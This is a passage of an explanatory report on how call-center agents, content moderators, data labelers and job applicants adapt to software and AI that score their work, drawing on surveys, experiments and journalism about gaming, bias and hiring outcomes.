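Genesys also offers an empathy score, which it explains in Genesys' *Understand agent empathy analysis*. The software labels each of the agent's phrases as empathetic, neutral or unhelpful. If E is the number of empathetic phrases and U the number of unhelpful ones, the score is

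100 × (E − U) / (E + U)

An agent with two empathetic phrases and three unhelpful ones gets −20. Adding four apologies would raise the score to +33 if the software counted them as empathetic, even if they didn't help the caller. Neutral phrases don't count, so an agent who says "I'm glad to hear that" once and nothing unhelpful gets 100, the highest possible score. Genesys lists "There is nothing we can do" as an example of an unhelpful phrase, although it is sometimes true.

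In newer systems, an LLM reads the transcript and answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent acknowledged the customer's concern. Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, who work for the call-center software company Observe.AI, describe this design in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026).

Employers then combine the results from many calls into a score for each worker. Christl's study shows what the software can do, but not how many employers use each function or what they do with the scores. The best recent source on those questions is Pannini and Benassi's *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (2026). Their November 2025 survey of more than 700 British call-center workers found that 81.3% of agents in telecoms and finance were under constant voice recording. Such recording typically, but not always,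 includes sentiment analysis, so the share of agents with sentiment scores is probably somewhat lower.

Pannini and Benassi also interviewed union representatives from eight call centers, who said that sentiment metrics can change variable pay, the bonus part of a wage, by up to 40%. For someone who usually gets a £200 monthly bonus, that would be £80. The 40% is the maximum they reported, so the typical effect may be much smaller.

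Scores can also affect careers. In late 2024, the news site Rest of World reported on Renzo Bahala, a trainee in the Philippines at the outsourcing company Concentrix. Bahala said he could lose his incentive pay or his job if he repeatedly scored low, though his base pay was fixed. At the American cable company Spectrum, agents needed a sentiment score of at least 75% for four months in a row to qualify for advancement, according to Cam Stokes, a designer who describes working on a team there. About half of that team was missing its target. The Spectrum details are one person's account, and Stokes is speculating when he suggests that a hard target helps the company hold down wages.

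### Why employers want to score every call

Human reviewers usually check less than 5% of calls, according to Mayilvaghanan and colleagues. Bannon (2023) reported in the Wall Street Journal (*AI in the Workplace Is Already Here. The First Battleground?*) that managers at Comcast, another American cable company, used to grade one or two calls per agent each week.

When a supervisor hears only a few calls, an agent's review depends a lot on luck. Suppose 10% of an agent's calls go badly and a supervisor listens to two calls a week, chosen at random. After four weeks, the supervisor has a 43% chance of having heard no bad calls and a 19% chance of having heard at least two. Two equally good agents could easily get very different reviews. If each agent took 600 calls that month, software that scored all of them would find roughly 60 bad ones per agent, provided it could recognize a bad call.

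Employers also use the software because it applies one standard to everybody, whereas supervisors differ and have biases. Scoring every call also makes it easier to find recurring problems and decide what training people need. Some workers agree. Chasity Miller, a Comcast agent who scored very well, told Bannon that the AI scores were more scientific than a manager's view of one or two calls.

But scoring more calls reduces only random error. If the software wrongly takes 5 points off every call because of an agent's accent, the average over 600 calls will also be 5 points too low. The employer may trust that average more because it is stable.

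Constant scoring also removes some leeway that may have helped callers. At his previous job, where people checked calls at random, Bahala could talk to a caller for longer without always being noticed. At Concentrix the AI monitored every call, and he said he couldn't go beyond five to seven minutes.

### What workers do to raise their scores

The clearest published example of adaptation comes from Bahala, who told Rest of World that he nudges customers toward words that score well, such as "yes", "perfect" and "great". The Genesys documentation lists two of these as positive examples, although Rest of World doesn't name the software that Concentrix used. If "great" were worth 5 points, getting the caller to say it once would raise the call that scored −3 to +2. An agent might do that by asking "Does that sound great?" instead of "Is that all right?" This is gaming, because it changes what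 the customer says without making the customer any happier.

Miller told Bannon that Comcast's system rewarded "ambassador", "superfast" and "let me summarize everything we did today", all of which she found easy to say. A summary at the end of a call may well help the customer, so using that phrase could partly improve the service. Saying "superfast" seems less likely to help. Miller said she didn't think she performed better than colleagues who scored lower, many of whom weren't saying "the magic words".

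Miller also believed the system gave higher scores for ending a sentence with an upward inflection, because her supervisor had told her it measured tone and pitch. Comcast's spokesman said the company had turned that function off because it didn't make the scores more accurate. If so, sounding cheerful for the software didn't help agents' scores, much as the robotic voices some people use on the Pearson test don't help theirs.

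Some workers never find out what raises their score. Lise Hildebrand Stern, who worked for Spectrum, said the AI marked her down for missing keywords, but she never learned which ones. She quit after nine months. Stokes reports that Spectrum supervisors gave varying, sometimes contradictory advice about the score. This secrecy makes the score harder to game, but it also makes it harder for agents to know how to improve.

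Repeated expressions of sympathy are weak evidence of adaptation because employers were already scripting them. Fortune (2016) described an agent who thanked a customer for five years of loyalty, apologized sincerely and mentioned a personal love of television before confirming that the cable was out. Some software now enforces scripts. At the home-repair company HomeServe, a virtual agent called Charlie required workers to say specific words and penalized them if they didn't. A worker following the employer's orders can therefore sound just like one gaming the score.

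Claims from vendors don't add much. Cresta, which sells call-center AI, says in *How to gamify (not game) with Generative AI in the contact center* that agents have long been able to "outsmart" such systems, but it is pitching its own product. The outsourcing company TTEC says that empathetic phrases raise a call's sentiment score, and takes this as proof that empathy works. Since the score depends partly on the agent's wording, some of that rise may be automatic.

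Agents could also protect their scores by transferring angry callers or hanging up on them. Genesys reports how many calls each agent transfers, how many last less than ten seconds and how many the agent ends first, so an employer could look for this. Or agents could bring in a colleague, because Genesys excludes from the empathy score any part of a call in which two agents deal with the customer at once. There seems to be no published case of agents doing any of these things because of a sentiment score.

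The direct evidence of gaming comes from a few workers who described their own habits to journalists. Nobody appears to have compared the same workers' calls before and after sentiment scoring began, or checked whether customers' problems got solved more or less often.

### Fundraisers who saw fewer checks

The best evidence that call-center workers respond to checking comes from a 1994 experiment that didn't involve AI, which Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002) analyzed in *Monitoring, Motivation and Management*. The company in the experiment raised money for charities by phone from 16 call centers. It paid workers bonuses for the donations they reported, without waiting for the money to arrive, so they could profit by reporting pledges that nobody had made. To catch this, the company called back some of the supposed donors and cut workers' bonuses for the bad calls it found.

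Call-backs were expensive, and the company wanted to know how few it needed. At four centers, it called back 25% of donors but told the workers about only some of the bad calls it found, as if it were checking 10%, 5%, 2% or none of their pledges. This let it measure cheating accurately while the workers saw less checking. Neither the workers nor their immediate supervisors knew about the experiment. At the other 12 centers, the company reduced the actual call-back rate to 5%.

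A call counted as suspicious if the donor's number was disconnected, or if the person denied pledging or said they had only wanted information. On average, there were 2.1 suspicious calls per 100 confirmed pledges. The table gives the estimated increase in suspicious calls the week after each rate of visible checking, compared with a rate of 25%.

| Share of pledges that appeared to be checked | Extra suspicious calls per 100 confirmed pledges |
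|---|---|
| 15% | 0.2 |
| 10% | 0.2 |
| 5% | 1.9 |
| 2% | 0.6 |
| 0% | 3.1 |

The increases in cheating at 15% and 10% could be due to chance. They also rely largely on data from the months before the experiment, when the company was reducing checks at every center and other things may have changed too. Cheating was lower at 2% than at 5%, but it rose most when checking seemed to have stopped.

Many workers didn't take advantage of the lack of visible checks. At the center that had none, 16 of the 39 workers surveyed had more suspicious calls in the second week of the experiment than in the first. Nagin and colleagues also found that workers who felt well treated by the company reacted less when suspicious calls went unreported. Each unreported call predicted about 0.9 more suspicious calls the following week among these workers, and 1.6 among the rest. Workers' attitudes weren't assigned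 at random, so fair treatment may not be the cause of the difference.

This experiment supports employers' claim that people behave worse when nobody checks. But a call-back tests almost exactly what the company cares about, whether the donor made a pledge. Sentiment scores measure positive language, which an agent can add without helping anyone. More call-backs make inventing a pledge less profitable, whereas scoring more calls for sentiment gives workers more chances to profit from saying "superfast". The experiment therefore doesn't show whether scoring every call for sentiment improves service.

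### Angry callers, failed bots and accents

Workers have little control over part of their score. In the Genesys example, the agent's words scored well, but the caller's words brought the total below zero.

Sometimes another machine has upset the caller. Bannon describes a call in which HomeServe's bot, Charlie, wrongly identified a caller as wanting to enroll in a repair plan. The man had a burst pipe and was waiting for a repair. When Johnathan Bragg, one of the company's top sales agents, repeated Charlie's line, "I see you're trying to enroll", the man became furious. A sentiment score for that call would have counted the bot's mistake against Bragg. HomeServe was also planning to use Charlie to grade its workers.

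In Call Centre Helper's *How AI Agents Are Quietly Reshaping Handle Time, Sentiment, and QA Scores*, the software company Calabrio argues that this is a general problem, because agents can seem to cause bad feeling that a failed bot created before they joined the conversation. Calabrio sells tools for measuring calls, so it has a commercial interest in this claim, but workers describe the same thing. Slashdot's *Call Center Workers Are Tired of Being Mistaken for AI*, which quotes a Bloomberg story, mentions a Concentrix agent whose customers are often already shouting by the time they accuse her of being an AI.

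Callers' bad moods would roughly cancel out over hundreds of calls if every agent got a similar mix of callers, but agents often don't. Bots now handle many of the simple calls and pass the hard ones to people. Genesys also sells software that matches each caller to the agent it predicts will do best on a chosen target, such as keeping calls short. With such software, some agents could get angrier callers month after month, which would lower their average scores.

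Accents may also affect scores. A former Comcast agent with a Filipino accent told Bannon that she had ranked in the top 100 agents for four years in a row. After AI scoring began, her sentiment scores fell below the required level, although her supervisor said she was using the right words. Comcast and Spectrum both say that they don't score tone or pitch. Even if that is right, an accent can affect the transcript, and agents may get no credit for a keyword that the software transcribes wrongly. HomeServe's British bot routinely sent calls to the wrong department because it confused "leak" with "lake" in British accents.

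Many other workers share this worry. In *Written Comments for AI Insight Forum on Workforce* (Salaam), an officer of the Communications Workers of America reports complaints from workers of color that software misjudges their empathy, and from others that it doesn't recognize their pronunciation. In the union's 2023 survey of nearly 3,000 call-center members, most said that automated feedback tools made their stress worse. Some of the British union representatives suspected that sentiment software disadvantages neurodivergent workers. None of this evidence shows how many points workers lose for an accent or a flat voice.

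The experiment by Mayilvaghanan and colleagues comes closer to a measurement, though it tested LLM graders on written transcripts. They took 3,000 real calls and changed details that should not affect the result, such as the agent's name, or whether the agent said "I understand" or "I am so incredibly sorry to hear that". Between 5.4% and 13.0% of the yes-or-no verdicts changed, depending on which of 18 models did the grading. These rates count changes in either direction, and some of the changes may be random, so they don't show how much any group of workers loses.

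Information about the agent's past performance had the largest effect, changing up to 16.4% of verdicts. If an employer shows the model old scores, one bad month could lower the next month's score. Telling the models to be fair helped only a little.

### When a manager can change the score

Pannini and Benassi found that workers felt less negative about sentiment analysis where they could easily ask a manager to review a badly scored call and correct the score. The finding is about attitudes, so it doesn't show that the corrected scores were more accurate. Workplaces that allow appeals may also treat people better in other ways, which could explain some of the difference. Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe (2026) interviewed 34 telecoms call-center workers in Britain and Greece for *Decentering Technology in the Datafied Workplace*. The workers tended to connect their concerns about new technology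 to company culture, business models and relations with managers.

A manager who listens to calls but can't change their scores doesn't help workers much. Hildebrand Stern's supervisor at Spectrum listened to her calls and told her she seemed to be doing a really good job, yet her scores kept falling. Spectrum's parent company says sentiment is only one part of its reviews and employees also get human input. Comcast agents told Bannon they generally couldn't challenge the AI scores, while the company said they could at any time.

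Some employers use the software only for coaching. Partnership on AI's *AI and Job Quality* reports that these workers could judge the feedback in context and adopt the suggestions that made sense, but that this context was often lost when the feedback went directly into performance evaluations. An agent can ignore negative feedback about a call with a furious customer when it is only coaching, but not when their bonus depends on the score.

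## Content moderators and data labelers under quotas and accuracy scores

Content moderators decide whether posts break a platform's rules, and data labelers tag text, images and video that companies use to train AI. Like call-center workers, both do fast, repetitive work that is constantly measured. In most of the documented cases, a human auditor or a simple rule scored the work, rather than an AI. These cases are still relevant because platforms score moderators on agreement with a second judgment, and an AI can now supply that judgment.

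### Speed and agreement

For *The secret lives of Facebook moderators in America*, Newton (2019) interviewed a dozen current and former employees of Cognizant, a contractor that moderated posts for Facebook in Phoenix. A moderator there made about 1,500 decisions a week. Facebook picked 50 or 60 of them at random, a Cognizant quality reviewer judged them again, and Facebook staff checked some of the reviewer's judgments. The moderator's "accuracy" was the share of these sampled decisions that the auditors agreed with. If a moderator rightly removed a post but chose a different reason from the auditor's, the decision still counted as an error.

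Two former Facebook moderators in Dublin described a similar score to The Irish Times in 2019. The two sources on TikTok are more partisan. Joseph Saveri Law Firm's *Second Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2022) makes allegations on behalf of two American moderators, and Gebrekidan's *Unveiling* (2026) is a union-supported report based on interviews with 11 workers in London. People did the auditing in all four workplaces.

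| Workplace | Items | Seconds per item | Accuracy target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, Phoenix | Up to 400 a day | Under 30 | 95% |
| Facebook, Dublin | 300–400 on an average night | 20–30 | 95%, later 98% |
| TikTok, United States (alleged) | Up to 1,000 a day | 15 | Up to 90% |
| TikTok, London | 1,000 a day, later 172 an hour | About 21 | Above 90% |

Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) denies that reviewers had to review a set number of posts. Moderators in Phoenix had no formal quota, but managers asked for an explanation when a moderator's daily count fell into the 200s. Moderators told the Washington Post, in a story reprinted by HeraldNet, that constant measurement of their accuracy pressured them as much as a quota.

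Auditors checked so few decisions that a Phoenix moderator's weekly score depended a lot on luck. Two errors in 55 decisions give a score of 96%, and three give 94.5%, which is below the target. If auditors would accept 97% of a moderator's decisions, the moderator would still miss the target in about 23% of weeks. Some errors weren't the moderator's fault. Six current and former employees told Newton they had made mistakes because an outdated instruction was at the top of their internal news feed.

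### A borderline post

In January 2019, Facebook told moderators to consider recent romantic upheaval when judging posts that expressed hatred of a gender. "I hate all men" still broke the rules, but it became acceptable if the writer had just broken up with a boyfriend.

Suppose someone posts "My ex got married today. I hate all men." The moderator is 70% sure that the policy's exception for romantic upheaval covers a wedding, so the post should stay up. But the moderator has noticed that the auditors apply the exception only when a post mentions a breakup, and thinks there is an 80% chance that they would want this one removed. By that estimate, leaving the post up has a 20% chance of earning the point and removing it has an 80% chance (if the reason is obvious), regardless of how the moderator reads the policy.

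Leaving a post up can be safer for a moderator because a removal earns the point only if the moderator gives the same reason as the auditor. Say the auditor is 60% likely to want a post removed, and equally likely to call it hate speech or bullying. Removing it for either one of those reasons has a 30% chance of earning the point, while leaving it up has a 40% chance. None of the moderators quoted by Newton or The Irish Times describes choosing a safe label in this way. But Chris Gray, who worked in Dublin, said "you're trying to second-guess the system" when he described wondering whether to delete an execution video as terrorism, graphic violence or support for a terrorist organization.

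Guessing the auditor's answer isn't always gaming, because Facebook wanted any two people who reviewed the same post to make the same decision, and auditors' habits are partly evidence of what the company means by its policy. A moderator who knows nothing about those habits will usually do best by applying the policy as written. The score becomes misleading when auditors are wrong in ways that moderators know about. A Phoenix moderator whom Newton calls Miguel pointed out that if he and the auditor both allowed an obvious sale of heroin, the decision would count as correct.

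Researchers at the platforms recognize this weakness. *Statistical Methods for Auditing the Quality of Manual Content Reviews* (Yang, Smart and Theron, 2023), a paper from Google, treats the auditors' own judgment and bias as a source of error. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, notes that platforms rarely check their reported quality figures against anything outside the system that produces them.

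### Disputes, rushing and skipped breaks

Moderators could also raise their scores by changing the auditor's mind. In Phoenix they called a successful appeal "getting the point back". Because the auditor decided what counted as an error, moderators had good reason to appeal every one, until Cognizant began to require a more expert colleague's approval first. Some lobbied auditors in person, although the rules forbade it. One former auditor told Newton that five or six times in a year, moderators had tried to intimidate him into changing a decision. A successful appeal raises the accuracy score by the same amount whether the auditor made a mistake or gave in to a persistent moderator.

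Disputes were also hard on the moderators. In Dublin, those who argued a case had to watch the same violent video again with the auditor. At TikTok in London, according to a moderator Gebrekidan interviewed, anyone who scored below 90% at least three times in a row was put on an improvement plan, which could end in dismissal. Workers often disputed the decisions behind these referrals.

There is less evidence on rushing. The court filing alleges that TikTok's American moderators often watched several videos at once to meet fixed speed quotas. London moderators mostly watched at double speed. At 172 videos an hour, watching a 42-second video at double speed leaves no time for the decision. Neither source measures how many extra mistakes rushing caused.

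TikTok's software also tracked how much of a shift moderators spent reviewing. A London worker said that even a bathroom break lowered this "utilization" score, and that nobody could spare the time for wellness sessions because they didn't count toward it. Moderators who skip those sessions raise their score without getting better at applying the policy. They probably get worse at it over time, since they watch killings and child abuse without that support.

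### When an AI decides first

Software now makes many of the first moderation decisions. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports that TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them through automated detection. The company had announced plans in August 2025 to lay off hundreds of London moderators. Meta has also cut human reviewers. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta employees told the Guardian the AI systems often miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans. Both could be right, since a system can do better on average and worse on hard cases. The 13% figure also depends on who decided what counted as a mistake.

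No platform appears to have said publicly whether it scores its remaining moderators on agreement with an AI, though the technical means have existed for years. Facebook (2020) described CLARA, a system that combined reviewers' decisions to estimate the right label for a post and treated a machine-learning model's score as an additional "artificial" reviewer. Facebook reported that CLARA could save up to 20% of reviews. If a platform graded moderators against such an estimate, those who agreed with the model would have an advantage.

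People tend to accept an AI's labels even when nobody rewards them for it. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 online workers label quotes from community discussions with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. Some saw labels suggested by an LLM and adopted them so often that the distribution of labels changed significantly. They were no faster than workers without suggestions, so they probably weren't just trying to finish sooner. Since the task was subjective, some of the suggestions may have persuaded them.

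For *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from companies' emissions tables, and planted errors among the figures. Participants caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes, but only 31% of those that required them to understand the labeling rules. If this carries over to moderation, reviewers will miss the AI's mistakes most often on posts where the policy is hard to apply.

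Some participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one, and they rejected fewer figures. This is a documented case of people choosing the label that makes less work for them. Their overall accuracy didn't fall, because they also rejected fewer correct figures. People with favorable attitudes toward AI missed more errors, and a bonus for the 10% who best matched experts' answers made no clear difference. Neither experiment paid people to agree with the AI. Doing so would presumably make them defer to it more, but it isn't known how much more.

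### Volunteers scored by an algorithm

The closest real case is Community Notes, a program in which volunteers on the social network X write notes that add context to posts and rate one another's notes. An algorithm decides which notes to publish. It predicts each rating as

μ + h + i + f × g

Here μ is a constant and h is how generous the rater is. The rater's viewpoint is f and the note's slant is g, so their product is high when the two match. The remaining term, i, is the note's general helpfulness, and X publishes a note if i is at least 0.4. This is meant to favor notes that people with opposing views both find helpful.

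In September 2022, X began to score raters on whether their ratings matched the algorithm's eventual verdict, and new contributors needed a minimum score before they could write notes. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings before and after the change. The share of raters on the minority side of the viewpoint scale fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those still on that side were closer to the center. The share of minority raters' ratings that went to controversial notes also fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters. They may have been avoiding notes likely to lower their scores.

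This is some of the best evidence that people move toward an algorithm's verdict when their score depends on agreeing with it, although the algorithm builds that verdict from other people's ratings. It doesn't prove that the score caused the shift, because X relaxed its definition of a helpful note at about the same time and Elon Musk bought the company that October. But Alimohammadi and colleagues found a larger shift among raters who were active before the change than among those who joined afterward, which fits their explanation.

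### Keeping the mouse moving

Moderators mostly take whatever comes next in a queue. Some data labelers can choose their tasks, so a badly designed score can affect both which work they do and how they do it. In *digital boss*, Salomons (2026) describes joining an AI-training site in late 2025. The site required workers to install a tracking program, which used a fixed rule to count mouse movement as work. Anyone whose productivity score fell below 65% risked restricted access to tasks.

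Salomons started moving the mouse around the desk while reading, and between sentences while typing. This gamed the score but probably did little harm to the labels. Salomons also stopped taking tasks that involved reading or watching video, because they lowered the score no matter how well Salomons did them, so the company was discouraging people from doing the tasks that needed the most attention. This is one person's account and doesn't show how many others did the same. Complaints about scoring seem to be more common, since *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a union report on American data workers from AWU-CWA and TechEquity, lists unclear evaluation metrics and time pressure among their working conditions.

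Companies can also score labelers with test items, questions whose answers they already know. These measure the work more directly than a mouse tracker does, but they can miss important problems. Schroeder and colleagues mixed two test items in with each worker's 20 quotes, chosen from cases where nearly everyone in a pilot had agreed. Workers failed 11.6% of them, and the rate did not differ significantly for people who saw AI suggestions. Easy items like these can catch someone who isn't reading, but they didn't reveal the AI's strong influence on the other labels.

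### From gamed labels to the next model

A model trained on labels that people chose to please an auditor, an algorithm or a tracker will learn those labels as if they were correct. If a company then uses that model to suggest labels or make first decisions, reviewers who defer to it will pass its mistakes on to the next model. This could already happen in moderation, since Gebrekidan reports that the London moderators' decisions helped to train TikTok's detection systems.

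Suppose an AI labels 1,000 posts and gets 100 wrong. Reviewers correct 31% of the errors, the same share of hard errors that people caught in the emissions experiment, and leave the correct labels alone. That leaves 69 wrong labels. If the company tests the AI against the reviewed data, it will count only 31 errors and put the AI's accuracy at 96.9% instead of 90%. If it also scores reviewers on agreement with the AI, they will lose points for the 31 corrections.

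Researchers have apparently measured only parts of this loop. When Schroeder and colleagues used the AI-influenced labels to test LLMs on the same task, the models' measured performance rose significantly. Beck and colleagues warn that reviewers' errors could carry over into later models, but they didn't train any.

Community Notes comes closest to a complete feedback loop, because X scores raters on their agreement with its algorithm and keeps refitting the algorithm to their ratings. The average squared error of the algorithm's predictions for the following week was 76% higher in the three months after the change than in the three months before. Alimohammadi and colleagues see this as a sign of strategic rating. But raters who followed the majority should arguably be easier to predict, so new raters and new topics may explain much of the increase.

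Researchers could directly measure the damage done by scoring labelers on their agreement with an AI. They would train one model on labels from people scored that way and another on labels from people scored against independent experts, then test both models on new expert labels.

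## Job applicants assessed by AI

Call-center agents and content moderators are scored week after week, so they can work out some of what raises their scores. Job applicants usually hear only yes or no. Most know little about the software that assesses them, so they have to guess what it rewards.

### More analytical for a machine

*AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports twelve studies with 13,342 participants. People who thought an AI would assess them described themselves as more analytical and less intuitive than people who expected a human assessor. The researchers call this the AI assessment effect.

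In a pilot study, Goergen and colleagues looked for the effect on Upwork, a website where companies hire freelancers. They posted two versions of a job ad for an event planner. One said that an AI would assess the applications, and the other said that a human would. Applicants had to rate themselves from 1 (strongly intuitive) to 7 (strongly analytical). Across the 278 usable applications, the average rating was 4.41 for the AI version and 4.02 for the human version.

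That difference is only just statistically significant (p = .042), and the researchers could not guarantee random assignment on Upwork. They invited 1,861 freelancers and fewer than one in five applied, so the two versions may have attracted different kinds of people. The question also asked applicants to describe themselves in a way that would convince the AI or the recruiter, which is close to asking them to tailor their answers.

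In Study 1, 513 online participants imagined applying to a fictional college, where either an AI or a person, assigned at random, would assess how they approached an unspecified task. They then rated statements such as "I would figure things out logically" on a 7-point scale. Analytical statements averaged 6.00 with an AI assessor and 5.59 with a human one, while intuitive statements averaged 4.20 with an AI and 4.82 with a human. The analytical gap is 0.44 standard deviations, so a random person from the AI group would score as more analytical than a random person from the human group about 62% of the time.

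People applying to an imaginary college risk nothing by claiming to be logical. In Study 4, Goergen and colleagues offered 1,789 people the chance to qualify for a real pool of research participants. Each person ranked eight traits, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. The ranks of the four analytical traits add up to 10 if all four come first, and to 18 if the two kinds are evenly mixed. The median was 16 for people who expected an algorithm to assess them and 18 for those who expected a person. People therefore also present themselves as more analytical to an algorithm when their answers have consequences, though the effect is small (r = .11).

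Evidence from ordinary job applicants is weaker. In a survey of 1,421 people who had just taken a game-based hiring test, those who more strongly suspected that an algorithm was assessing them reported adjusting their behavior more, but the correlation was only .12.

### What people think an AI wants

Goergen and colleagues attribute the effect to a belief that AI gives more weight to analysis than to emotion or intuition. Participants in Study 1 rated how much their assessor would prioritize analytical qualities, with averages of 5.79 for the AI and 4.19 for the human. People who held this belief more strongly also described themselves as more analytical. That is only a correlation, so the researchers tried to change the belief in two further experiments.

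In Study 5a, some participants first had to write how their expectations about the algorithm could be wrong. In Study 5b, some first had to write a reason an algorithm might also be able to focus on emotions and intuition. Everyone then did the ranking task from Study 4. The table gives the median sum of ranks for the analytical traits, and a lower sum means a more analytical self-description.

| Assessor | Study 5a | Study 5b |
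|---|---|---|
| Human | 20 | 20 |
| AI | 18 | 19 |
| AI, after the writing task | 20 | 21 |

Questioning the belief removed the effect, and thinking about an AI's grasp of emotion slightly reversed it. The writing tasks also made many people quit; in Study 5a, 196 people dropped out of the group that had to write, compared with 27 and 28 in the other two groups. Those who stayed may have differed from those who left, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain. But in both experiments, what people believed about the AI made a difference.

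Many employers tell applicants that an AI does the first screening and a human makes the final decision. When Study 6 used this description, the median was 19, compared with 18 for an AI alone and 20 for a human alone.

In Study 3, people assessed by AI also described themselves as less creative, less willing to take risks and less concerned with ethical and social questions. They said they would put in less effort too, much as some of the food-bank volunteers spent less time on messages for an AI. These comparisons were exploratory, so they need repeating.

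### Tailoring for an imagined grader

De Bellis sums up the findings in the University of St.Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* (2025): "We become what we believe AI wants to see". Applicants may be adapting to criteria the AI doesn't use, because current models can respond to emotional language and an employer can tell them to reward it.

A score can lose validity this way even if the real grader is accurate. Suppose an employer wants a warm, sociable event planner and uses software that accurately measures the warmth each applicant shows. One applicant's true warmth is 8 out of 10, but she thinks an AI doesn't value feelings, so she shows only 5. Another applicant has a warmth of 6, has no theory about AI, and shows 6. The software ranks the second applicant first. The first applicant's attempt to game the score lowered it, and a more accurate grader would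 produce the same wrong ranking.

If every applicant changed by the same amount, their ranking would stay the same, but an employer with a fixed pass mark would still have a problem. Goergen and colleagues tried to estimate the size of that problem in Study 3. They asked 1,138 people to describe themselves twice, at least four days apart. In the first round, the average analytical score was 5.42 for people who had heard nothing about an assessment, 5.60 for those expecting a human assessor and 5.85 for those expecting an AI. People therefore adjusted for human assessors too, but they adjusted more than twice as much for an AI.

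The researchers then supposed that an employer accepts anyone who scores above 6. Under that rule, 27% of participants would get the job only if an AI assessed them, and other pass marks gave similar patterns. The 27% figure probably overstates the AI's effect, because people's answers to the same questions vary from day to day, and the pass mark is close to the average score, so small changes move many people across it. A fair estimate would subtract the people who would pass only with a human assessor, but the paper's main text doesn't give that number. The figure is also based on how people describe themselves, which is easier to change than performance on a skills test.

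Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2026) warn in the Harvard Business Review that candidates who all play up their analytical side will look more alike. An employer would then learn less from each application, even if it guessed correctly that everyone was exaggerating.

Explaining the process to applicants may give them less reason to make up their own idea of how the AI grades. The University of Georgia's *Interviewing with AI?* describes a study of automated interviews, *From Opacity to Transparency*, in which telling applicants more about the process let them be more authentic. One of the researchers says applicants need to understand the process as well as they understand an interview with a person, though they don't need to know which model analyzes their video.

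### Coaching for AI interviews

Applicants who don't know what the software rewards can pay coaches for advice. The World Economic Forum's *In South Korea, you can take a class* (2020), a reprinted Reuters report, describes a consultancy in Seoul that charged up to 100,000 won (about $86) for a three-hour package on AI hiring. Its consultant, Park Seong-jung, said he had spoken to more than 700 students, graduates and lecturers in 2019. He told one class to "smile with your eyes" and not just with the lips. This was a reasonable guess at the time, since one system that Reuters examined counted expressions of "fear" and "joy". The system also analyzed applicants' choice of words.

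More recent advice from the United States focuses on speech. The Vindicator's *Your next job interview could be with an AI bot* (2026), an Associated Press story, tells applicants to practice their answers out loud and to be especially clear and descriptive, because software may miss what a human interviewer would notice. The reporter tried a demonstration interview with an AI-generated face and found no point in smiling at it. Clear, detailed answers would also help with a human interviewer, so applicants who follow this advice are at least partly improving their interview skills. Practicing a smile for a camera is closer to gaming, unless the job involves smiling at customers.

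Advice about facial expressions may still apply in some places. A Korean product called Monster assesses an applicant's posture and attitude as well as their answers, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"Here Is Applicant A's Interview Score"... Muhayu's 'Monster' Has the Answer*. It combines ratings of more than ten qualities, including sincerity, into a total score. Applicants can't easily tell whether an employer's software analyzes their face or only a transcript.

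Coaching has also become a public service. In January 2026, the South Korean city of Ansan announced a practice center in its city hall with three booths for AI interviews, and residents can also practice from home (The Asia Business Daily's *Ansan City Launches 'AI Interview Experience Center'*). Free practice could reduce the advantage of people who can afford a coach, but it spreads whatever habits the practice software rewards.

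There is little evidence that any of this raises scores. Members of Park's online chat room thanked him for their success, but some would have succeeded without a class. Skousen, Steffen and colleagues (2022), in *Asynchronous Video Interviews and Artificial Intelligence*, tested AI feedback on a large interview service and did not find that it improved performance. Their study is several years old and did not test human coaches.

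### Applicants with their own AI

Applicants can also have an AI write or speak for them. *What happens when an AI interviewer meets AI interviewee?* (Cawley, 2026) reports on a YouTuber who staged an interview with an AI on each side. This was a stunt, not evidence of how many real applicants do the same.

More is known about written applications. Columbia Business School describes experiments by Bo Cowgill, Nataliya Langburd Wright and Pablo Hernandez-Lagos on job applications and startup pitches. When candidates used generative AI, evaluators became 4% to 9% worse at telling skilled candidates from less qualified ones. This is a modest loss, but according to the Associated Press story, easy online forms and AI writing tools have also flooded recruiters with applications, so recruiters are turning to AI interviews.

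An interview can catch some of the exaggeration in those applications. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) studied an AI that interviews applicants for 30 to 40 minutes, asks follow-up questions and rates each skill. For a junior programming job, 21% of the people who completed the interview had listed at least one required skill in which the AI found no proficiency. About 7.5% had listed all three required skills and could demonstrate none. An independent programmer checked 180 of the AI's skill ratings and agreed with all but seven (96%). In those seven cases, the AI's rating was higher than the programmer's.

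In the same company's system, a keyword-based résumé score had become almost useless for choosing among the top applicants because so many scored close to the maximum. Keyword padding may be one reason, although a crude formula would also give many honest résumés similar scores. An interview that rates a skill through follow-up questions measures something an applicant can't quickly add to a résumé. This protects against padding only if applicants answer without help, and the company also gives each interview a proctoring score.

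### Who gets hired, and who leaves

The largest field experiment, Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* (2026), randomly assigned applicants for customer service jobs to an interview with a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. Human recruiters assessed every interview, including those the AI conducted, and decided whom to hire. According to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer, 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to be working there after 30 days.

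People hired after AI interviews were no less productive than those hired after interviews with human recruiters. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) notes that only some hires had performance records, and that the three performance measures covered different sets of workers. Applicants gave more relevant information and used fewer filler words with the AI than with human recruiters. The AI's interviews were more structured, so these differences may be a response to better questions and have little to do with what applicants believed about AI.

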